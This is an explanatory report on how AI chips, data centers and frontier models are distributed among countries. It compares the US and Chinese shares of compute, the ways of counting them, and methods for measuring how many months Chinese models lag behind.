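# How frontier AI models and AI data centers are distributed among countries

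## How AI chips, data centers and models are assigned to countries

A few countries develop nearly all of the most capable AI models and hold most of the specialized chips that train and run them. The United States ranks first and China second on the usual measures, but the gap between them depends heavily on what is counted. Figures for China range from just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, or compute, to about 32% of the world's data-center power. These figures conflict less than they appear to because they describe different things at different dates, and some have little to do with AI.

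### Chips, data centers and the H100-equivalent

A data center is a building or campus full of computers, with the electricity supply and cooling they need. Most data centers run ordinary services such as websites, payrolls and photo storage. An AI data center holds large numbers of AI chips, which are processors designed to multiply big tables of numbers, the operation that makes up most of the work in modern AI. Nvidia's chips, called GPUs, are the best known. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Huawei makes the Ascend line in China. The largest known system in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by the US company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it had 200,000 AI chips, $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

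A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, a very large collection of numbers, as it processes enormous amounts of text and other data. One chip would need centuries to do this for a frontier model, so developers divide the work among many chips, which have to exchange partial results constantly. A decade ago, a handful of GPUs was enough to train a leading model. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the number now needed at tens of thousands of AI chips. They add that performance at this scale depends heavily on how quickly the chips communicate and how well software coordinates them. For training, 50,000 chips spread across a hundred server rooms are therefore a poor substitute for 50,000 chips on one campus.

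Inference, which means running the finished model for users, takes far fewer chips per request than training does, but a large number of requests takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it used roughly as much compute for inference as for research and training combined, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute whose open databases supply many of the public figures on who has AI chips.

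Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to mean much, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI uses this rule:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ an H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

"8-bit" is a short number format that suits AI arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot calculate in 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI compares 16-bit performance. Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100, so one million of them count as half a million H100e. This conversion can greatly change a comparison. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly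 6 million, but that these chips will provide only about 4% as much compute as Nvidia's.

Chips fall short of their peak ratings by different amounts, though. The H100e unit also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter greatly for inference. Epoch AI has built a second index that includes both. On that index, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running collection of its findings, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in one year, while rated compute grew 2.6 times. If newer chips account for that difference, a country that buys mostly the newest ones has a larger share of the world's useful inference capacity than of its total H100e.

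### Hosting, owning and using

Even with a common unit, anyone adding up national shares has to choose a test for assigning each chip to a country. For example, a US cloud company might own a chip in a Malaysian data center and rent it over the internet to a Chinese developer that uses it to train a model. The chip counts for Malaysia by hosting (where the hardware stands), for the United States by ownership, and for China by use. The choice of test can change which country many chips count for.

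The best test depends on the concern. Malaysia supplies the electricity and can apply its laws to the data center. The US company decides whom to rent to, within American rules, and the Chinese developer gets an improved model. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make a similar distinction across the whole supply chain, between a firm's home country and the country where the operations take place. Of the positions Liu and Turobov recorded, nine are linked to Switzerland through companies headquartered there and one through operations there. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its firms and four on its territory. They argue that a government's options depend partly on which kind of link it has, and that neither kind alone establishes government control.

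Use is the hardest of the three to observe, because cloud companies rarely publish who rents what. Epoch AI's estimates of use cover only five developers, all American or part of American companies. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of what they used. These figures are medians with wide ranges. DeepMind's range runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders have to guess how Google splits its chips among its own lab, its cloud customers and products such as search.

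ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to roughly an eighth of the world's compute. This total includes domestic chips, chips bought legally from abroad, smuggled chips and cloud compute that Chinese companies use remotely.

Models are easier to assign to a country. By convention, a model belongs to the country of the organization that developed it, regardless of where it was trained, and national counts of notable models follow this rule. The rule can still be ambiguous for companies such as Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London and an American parent company.

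### Four ways of counting the world's AI chips

Epoch AI keeps four datasets that bear on national shares. They start from different kinds of evidence about chips: announcements, sales, buildings and border crossings.

Pilz and colleagues used the announcements to build a dataset called GPU Clusters. They found candidate systems through automated web searches, existing lists of supercomputers and company statements, then looked up each system's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. They included systems that were on a single campus, used AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the best system running at the time. They calculated each system's performance by multiplying its number of chips by the advertised speed of each chip, then added up the 470 systems by country. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China had 15%.

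Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset captures 10–20% of the world's capacity, though it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. They believe the distribution is still broadly representative, but this is hard to check, and a fairly modest bias would matter. China's true share would be 26% if the search found Chinese systems half as often as others, and 8% if it found them twice as often.

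Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and Chinese computing is generally opaque. This is reasonable for the quantity of chips but not for China's share, because many American chips are missing from the data too. Google keeps its TPUs in-house and rarely publicizes where it deploys them. It owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, most of it in TPUs.

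Epoch AI's downloadable table lists planned sites alongside working ones. One row is a later phase of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, dated 2030, and another is a rumored Meta campus that Epoch AI marks as unlikely. Each of these two rows lists about 20 million H100e, roughly equal to all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025. Adding up the H100e column without first removing such rows gives a meaningless total.

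AI Chip Owners, which Epoch AI released in April 2026, starts from chip sales. Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia has sold from the company's reported quarterly AI revenue and the prices of its chips. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025. It makes separate estimates for chips designed by Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI then divides the total among buyers using company filings, analysts' estimates and press reports of big purchases. Both the total and the split are uncertain, so it runs the calculation many times with varied inputs and reports the median with a 90% range.

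Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the companies that own them, so a rented chip counts toward the cloud company rather than the developer renting it. By this count, five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of those five.

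The method does not record where chips are located, so it counts a Microsoft chip in Malaysia the same way as one in Ohio. It also leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. China is the only country with its own category, and a significant minority of chips is grouped under "Other", so the shares held by countries such as France or India cannot be determined. A smaller problem is timing. Chipmakers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are in use.

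The AI Data Centers dataset tracks individual sites through satellite images and company disclosures. The images show which halls have been built and how much cooling equipment surrounds them. Because nearly all the electricity that chips draw turns into heat, the cooling equipment gives a fair estimate of a site's power, which in turn gives a rough estimate of its compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the dataset had more than 60 sites, some operating and some under construction, with about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of the top 60 were in China.

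The sites differ enormously in size, so the fact that three of the 60 are in China does not show China's share of compute. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The dataset covers about a quarter of the world's compute and provides little information about the many smaller sites. It is most useful for checking whether a campus that a company has announced exists yet.

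The newest of the four, AI Chip Imports, came out on October 27, 2026. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the release. Nearly every such chip therefore crosses a border on its way to a data center, and customs offices keep records of these shipments. To build the dataset, Epoch AI combines those records with estimates of domestic production, which matter most for China. Of all AI compute since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. For the first half of 2026, 何 reports a US share of 78%.

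Customs records have no category for the H100, however. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) points out that trade data record the product that crosses the border and not its components, so an iPhone counts as a phone whatever chips it contains. A server full of GPUs likewise counts as a computer. World Trade Atlas notes that the product codes are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs, and that dollar values mix price with quantity. Anyone estimating H100e from these records has to infer the type and number of chips.

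The records also depend on people declaring what they ship. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. A count based on Malaysia's export records would have assigned the unrecorded servers to the wrong country.

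### China's share, from 5% to 32%

The rival figures for China line up as follows. The US column has gaps where no comparable number exists.

| Measure | China | United States | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 (AI Chip Owners) | just over 5% | over 70% for five companies alone | How much do Chinese companies own through legal sales? |
| Compute by destination since 2022 (AI Chip Imports) | about 10% | 72% | How much AI hardware has ended up in the country? |
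| Compute within reach (ChinaTalk) | about 12.5% | – | How much can Chinese developers draw on, at home and abroad? |
| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 (GPU Clusters) | 15% | about 75% | Where are the large systems that the public knows about? |
| Number of AI chips since 2022 (AI Chip Imports) | about 18% | – | How many chips has the country acquired, fast or slow? |
| Power of all data centers | about 32% (31.9 GW) | about 54% (53.7 GW) | How much electricity can data centers of every kind take? |

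Smuggling explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Just over 5% of about 20 million H100e is about 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025, 660,000 H100e, would raise that to 1.7 million, or roughly 8%. Import data can include some smuggled chips that sales data miss, since China's customs office logged the servers on arrival in the Malaysian case. The remaining difference may arise because the import data are more recent and because the ownership estimates exclude chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei.

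ChinaTalk's estimate of one eighth also includes chips that never enter China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, judges that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, the 5% figure covers only about half of the compute Chinese developers use. ChinaTalk's estimate is rougher, but it is better for assessing which models China could train. The 5% figure is right for the narrower question of how much hardware Chinese firms have bought openly.

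The 15% from the cluster data is probably the weakest of the AI-specific figures by now, because its coverage is thin and it is old. The compute of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, and with that growth the total stock doubles at about the same pace. All the AI chips in the world in May 2025 would then make up only a quarter of the stock in November 2026. China's share by ownership has also fallen over time, so some of the gap between 15% and the newer figures may be a real decline, but it is impossible to tell how much from a sample of this kind.

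China's 18% share of chips and 10% share of compute come from the same dataset. Other countries have the remaining 82% of chips and 90% of compute, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to China's reliance on lower-performance chips and to US export controls, which limit the chips companies may sell there. A chip count is a fair guide to the size of an industry that makes, installs and maintains chips, but using it to measure AI capacity nearly doubles China's share.

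The 31.9 gigawatts cover more than AI, since they include every Chinese data center that streams video or processes payments. Even for AI alone, power would be a rough guide to compute, because newer systems do more computation per watt. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt in leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, a four-year-old system does about a third as much computation as a new one with the same power. The 32% still gives an idea of how much electricity China already delivers to computers, and electricity is one of the things a country needs to install more AI chips.

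Counting buildings is an even worse way to measure a country's share of AI. The AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University, counts 5,427 data centers in the United States. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites the same number from the insurer Allianz Trade, as 45% of the world total, which implies about 12,000 data centers worldwide. AI Data Centers lists a little over 60 sites, about half a percent of that total, and they account for roughly 27% of the world's AI compute (some are unfinished, so the comparison is loose). The other 99.5% include bank server rooms and telephone companies' halls, each of which counts as much as Colossus. Using the building count to measure AI would put the US share at 45% instead of 72%.

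### How concentrated compute is

The US share is similar across the AI-specific measures: 72% by imports, about 75% in the cluster data, and over 70% by ownership, counting only five companies. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the chips in the 72% are all in the United States and many belong to companies other than these five, while the five companies also own many chips abroad.

The US accounted for 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, which suggests that its share of the world's total is still rising. If that percentage held while the world's total doubled in nine months, the US share of the total would rise from 72% to 75%.

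Economists often sum up this kind of distribution with a Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 if a single country has everything, and it falls toward 0 as the shares become smaller and more numerous. With the import data the calculation is short:

- United States: 0.72² = 0.518
- China: 0.10² = 0.010
- all other countries, with 18% among them: between about 0.003 and 0.016

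The range in the last line covers two assumptions about how the 18% is divided. Ten countries with 1.8% each would add 0.003 to the index, while one country level with China and another with the remaining 8% would add 0.016. Either way, the index is between 0.53 and 0.55. Its inverse shows that compute is about as concentrated as if slightly fewer than two equal-sized countries shared all of it. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 0.18 (1,800 on the guidelines' scale).

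Squaring gives large shares so much weight that the United States accounts for over 95% of the index, so changes among the other countries barely affect it. If India or France tripled its share from 1% to 3%, the change would be important for that country but would raise the index by less than 0.001, not counting the effect of any share the United States lost.

The index also depends on the choice of measure. For the first half of 2026, the US share alone contributes 0.61 to it. Using data-center power gives an index of about 0.4, equivalent to about two and a half countries with equal shares. The index drops below 0.2 when it is calculated across owners instead of countries, because the American chips belong to several rival companies and the largest owner, Google, has only about a quarter of the world's compute.

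## Which countries produce the leading models

Chinese organizations contributed to almost a third of the world's notable AI models in 2025, about three times China's share of compute. But Epoch AI finds that every model to reach the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. These findings give very different impressions of how close the two countries are because the first covers all notable models and the second only the best model at each moment. Analysts also compare the computation that went into each country's models and estimate how many months each country trails the leader. The estimates in months are the most disputed, and those for China in 2026 range from about two months to about eight.

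### Counting notable models

The best-known national counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's database of notable models as of February 12, 2026. Epoch AI's staff choose the entries by hand, for reasons such as an advance in the state of the art, historical significance or a high number of citations. For 2025, the United States has 50 models, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. A few companies made many of these models, including OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. LG AI Research made four of South Korea's five.

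A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there. A model introduced by researchers in Beijing, Hong Kong and Illinois would count once each for China, Hong Kong and the United States, so the national figures can add up to more than the number of models. Of the 95 models in the database for 2025, 53% involved American institutions and 32% involved Chinese ones, but some models may be in both groups. The combined total for China and Hong Kong is 31 if the Hong Kong model had no mainland authors, and 30 if it did.

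A bigger weakness is that all models count equally. A model included because many researchers cited it adds as much to its country's total as GPT-5. The counts are a reasonable guide to how many groups in a country do work that others notice, and they separate the United States and China from everyone else. They are little use for comparing countries below South Korea, since a single release would double the total of France or Canada.

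### Comparing training compute

Weighting each model by the computation used to train it would make large models count for more. A country's share would be the number of arithmetic operations used to train its models, divided by the number used to train all models. These numbers are hard to find because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the details for several of their largest systems. Epoch AI then estimates the operations from the chips and training time, or from the size of the model and its training data. If it lacks that information too, it can infer the computation from the model's test scores. Stanford HAI concludes that American models use more computation than Chinese ones, but that nobody can fully verify the comparison for recent years.

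A small calculation shows how unstable a national share would be. It uses one 2025 model from each of seven developers, with estimates from Epoch AI in units of 10²⁴ operations:

- United States: Grok 4 (500), GPT-5 (66), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (33)
- China: Qwen3-Max (15), GLM-4.7 (4.4), DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2), Kimi K2 Thinking (4.2)

The American share of this total is 96%, but it falls to 78% without Grok 4, whose estimate Epoch AI labels "speculative". The total excludes Google because the table has no estimates for its recent flagship models. The figures still support the rougher conclusion that the biggest American training runs of 2025 were several times as large as the biggest Chinese ones, and possibly more than thirty times as large.

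A model's capability does not rise in proportion to the compute used to train it. On Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, Grok 4 scores 147.4. DeepSeek-V3.2, released almost five months later, scores 146.5 with less than a hundredth of the estimated training compute, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost entirely. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, but Chinese companies partly offset this disadvantage with more efficient designs. Training compute is therefore a poor measure of who has the best model, though it helps to show what each country's developers had the resources to try.

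### How to calculate a lag in months

Index points mean little to most people, so analysts often convert a difference in scores into a time lag. The lag is how long ago the leader's best model had the score that the follower's best model has now.

Suppose American models score 100 on January 1 and 110 on May 1, and a Chinese model scores 106 on July 1. No American model ever scored exactly 106, so there are several possible answers:

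- The first American model to score at least 106 came out on May 1, which gives a lag of 2 months.
- The last American model to score below 106 came out on January 1, which gives a lag of 6 months.
- A straight line between the American models rises 2.5 points a month and passes 106 about 2.4 months after January 1. The lag is then about 3.6 months.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes these options and prefers fitted lines, because comparing with the next stronger model underestimates the lag and comparing with the next weaker one overestimates it.

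*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), compares an open-weight model with the next model above it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 337 on a long-running index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so Kimi was 64 days behind at its release. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. A lag measured on a release day will therefore usually be shorter than one measured on an ordinary day.

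The US government uses fitted lines. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows its method from educational testing. It treats models as students and individual tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The statisticians fit θ and δ to all the results, then draw one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and measure how far apart in time the lines are. On their published scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times higher. If DeepSeek's model solves a given task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

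### The ranking of countries

Rankings that go beyond the United States and China are rare. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that the top 200 models came from only seven countries: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. GPT-5 was then the best model. China was less than six months behind it, and Israel, the last of the seven, was 11 months behind. The list has no Emirati or Saudi models, although both countries have model developers.

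Microsoft's follow-up, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), covers the use of AI and does not update the ranking, so the lags for countries such as France, Canada and Israel date from the time of GPT-5. Several generations of models have come out since. How widely a country uses AI has little to do with whether it produces leading models. The United Arab Emirates ranked first in use, at 64% of working-age people, and the United States ranked 24th, at 28.3%.

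In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed at 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1. In the November edition, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had since set a record of 174. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 also led the index that Raschka uses, with 368 points compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

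Kimi's lag of about three months is the shortest of any open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days (about six months) behind. Chinese developers therefore led American ones by roughly three months in open-weight models.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous flagship, scored 32.2% overall in a joint British and American evaluation in July. The top American models averaged 76.2%. One of its tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether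 it can build a complete working attack.

A model half a year behind the leading models can still do a lot. In a trial by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Why the estimates differ

Several groups have estimated how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, lags behind the frontier. They include DeepSeek itself, in a technical paper quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, and the British government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

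| Basis of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek selected and reported, as interpreted by NIST | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgment, quoted by CFR | 3 to 6 months |
| Hacking tests by UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Tests in five fields by NIST | about 8 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. On problems from a mathematics competition for high-school students, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Anyone who averages mostly tests like the mathematics one will find almost no gap. NIST committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it is harder to argue that it picked tests on which V4 Pro does badly. But NIST gives cybersecurity a fifth of the total weight, and someone interested mainly in office work or science could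 reasonably give it less.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, for example by training it on similar problems. PortBench is not public, which makes this much harder. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were 8–10 months behind on the private ones but only 4–6 months behind on the public ones. Tuning plausibly explains at least part of that difference, but probably not all of it, because the private tests may cover skills at which the trailing models are worse. Furniture assembly is an example of a neglected skill. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

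Raschka points out that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5.1 private for two months before releasing it, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro at once, the real gap between the two companies would be about four months instead of 64 days. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one, although the leader has less reason to hurry. The lag also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on October 23, 12 days before it published the weights, and measured from that date the lag is 52 days.

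Many of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, but newspapers often report them as comparisons of China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The categories don't match exactly, since Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed and Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo. When the best open-weight model is Chinese, China's lag on a test is at most as long as the open-weight lag, and it is shorter if a closed Chinese model scores higher. In the spring of 2026, the two lags were the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

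### Is the gap closing?

The most widely reported evidence that Chinese models are catching up with American ones comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. It put the average performance gap at 10–15% over the year to mid-2026, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reports that the figure had fallen to about 3% by October, the lowest on record, following the September release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. It also cites an estimate by Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University that China's lag has shrunk from two or three years to two or three months.

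These percentages are hard to interpret. China Daily also cites the AI Index, which found a gap of only 2.7% in March, a period for which Bloomberg Intelligence reports a gap of 10–15%. The gap between models' scores also shrinks as they approach full marks on a test, even if the weaker model isn't catching up on harder work.

The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese companies released no flagship models between late July and late October, only smaller and faster ones, while American companies released several. The best open-weight model was then 12 points behind the best closed one on the Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests that Artificial Analysis runs. That gap was about a fifth of the leader's score, even though the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence was at its lowest that month.

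The measured gap between the leading Chinese and US models can change within weeks. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave Moonshot AI's open-weight model a score of 55. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. No open-weight model had come so close to the top score before. Six weeks later, in December, the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

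By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on its release in the summer of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release that November. This is a real improvement, but a model's lag is smallest on release day. By late October, just before its successor appeared, Kimi K3 would have been around six months behind. Averages over longer periods have changed less. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at around three months in October 2025 and at four months for the first part of 2026. Its average for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months, with a range of four to 14. In cybersecurity, however, UK AISI found that the lag narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

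Measuring a lag in months can also obscure a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, which is nearly twice that pace. Three months of progress added about 3.5 points at the old rate and almost 7 at the new one, so a follower could stay three months behind while the gap in scores nearly doubled.

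Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the index Raschka uses. If it is also level on Epoch AI's index, it is 8 points behind Fable 5.2 there, the same as the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in the first months of 2026. This evidence fits a gap that widens and narrows as new models are released better than one that is steadily closing. It doesn't show that the gap widened permanently in late 2026, since one strong Chinese release could narrow it again, as Kimi's did in October.

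A lasting change may come. CFR suggests that American companies are using AI to speed up their own research, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models take effect. These are forecasts that can't be confirmed from the scores so far.

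### Which country a model belongs to

Every national ranking has to assign each model to a country, but the right country is unclear for Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London and an American parent company. Epoch AI classifies it inconsistently. Its table of open and closed models lists the lab under the United States, while the table in its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom.

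The claim that every frontier model since 2023 is American is true only if Google DeepMind counts as American. DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2025, before OpenAI's o3 overtook it in April. If DeepMind counts as British, the United Kingdom had the world's best model for a few weeks.

The AI Index also seems to count DeepMind's models as American. Its 2025 figures list 12 models for Google, including DeepMind's, and only one for the United Kingdom, so at most one of the 12 can have counted as British. This is surprising because, under the rule about authors, a single author at a London institution should be enough to give the United Kingdom a share.

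Whether Gemini should count as American or British depends on the purpose. For questions about control, it is American, because Google can decide when to release a Gemini model and who may use it, and Google is subject to American law. But counting DeepMind as purely American greatly understates Britain's pool of skilled researchers. A British government that wanted to build models at home could recruit from many experienced researchers, but it would have no right to use Gemini's weights.

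Relocation creates a similar problem. Suppose a startup in Beijing moves its head office to Singapore but keeps most of its engineers in China. A count by head office would credit its next model to Singapore, and a count by authors' institutions might credit both countries, even though the same people would be doing the work. China's total would hardly change, but Singapore could go from no notable models to one and look like a new producer. A sale to a foreign company can have the same effect without anyone moving. Recording each model's country as of its release date at least keeps old models from changing country when their developers do.

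Open-weight models also complicate country rankings, because a company can download one from abroad, train it further on its own language and publish the result under a new name. The new model is usually credited to that company's country. If the original was Kimi K3.1 Pro, the country could rank only a few months behind the United States despite having done a small fraction of the training.

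## The United States: how it came to host most AI compute

The United States already had about 70% of the world's known AI computing performance at the start of 2019, when governments and universities owned most of it. By March 2025 the US share was about 75%, and companies owned about 80% of the world total. Over the same years Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had long been strong in public supercomputing, became marginal. Pilz and colleagues document these changes with data on individual systems. They think the United States kept its lead because most of the companies that took over from governments were American.

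### From government laboratories to companies

The leading AI supercomputer in 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It had 27,648 Nvidia chips, cost about $200 million and needed 13 megawatts of power. The US Department of Energy ran it for research in many scientific fields, and AI was only one of its uses.

Countries compared such machines on the Top500, a voluntary list that ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve large sets of linear equations. The test uses 64-bit numbers, which many scientific simulations need, while AI models run well on 16-bit or shorter ones. A high place on the list is therefore weak evidence of AI capacity. Japan's Fugaku is about four-fifths as fast as Microsoft's Eagle on the Top500 test, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic because Fugaku has no GPUs or similar chips.

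China's share in the cluster data rose from about 20% in early 2019 to about 40% in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether this was a real trend. The top system in their data in mid-2021 was Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese system with 108,000 processors, and they were also unsure whether those processors count as AI chips. The data include so few systems that a single one that size can noticeably shift a country's share. US export controls on AI chips began in October 2022, and by March 2025 China's share had fallen to 15%.

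Meanwhile, companies had found commercial uses for AI and were expanding their computing power much faster than governments. The performance of their leading supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. Over six years, those rates amount to nearly 400-fold growth for companies and about 47-fold for the public sector. In March 2025, El Capitan, the largest known public system, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of the cost of Colossus.

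By then the known systems in the United States totaled 850,000 H100e, those in China 110,000 and those in the European Union 50,000. The true totals were probably five to ten times higher. Later estimates of the US share are similar. 何 reports that Epoch AI put it at about 75% of frontier capacity at the end of 2025. The US share of new compute in early 2026 was slightly higher.

### Cloud businesses, cash, chips and customers

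Several of the companies that built the largest AI clusters already ran enormous data centers. In 2019 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 68% of the world's cloud infrastructure market. They had sites, grid connections and experienced staff, and they could rent out any chips they didn't need. Companies can also convert older data centers to AI, as Meta did in early 2025 with Prometheus, an Ohio site that began as a conventional data center in 2017. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the site's power rising from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026.

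These companies could pay for much of the construction with profits from advertising, software and cloud services. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on compute clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. Companies and governments worldwide were on course to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers. Some of the $670 billion goes to sites abroad, so the figure overstates these companies' US spending.

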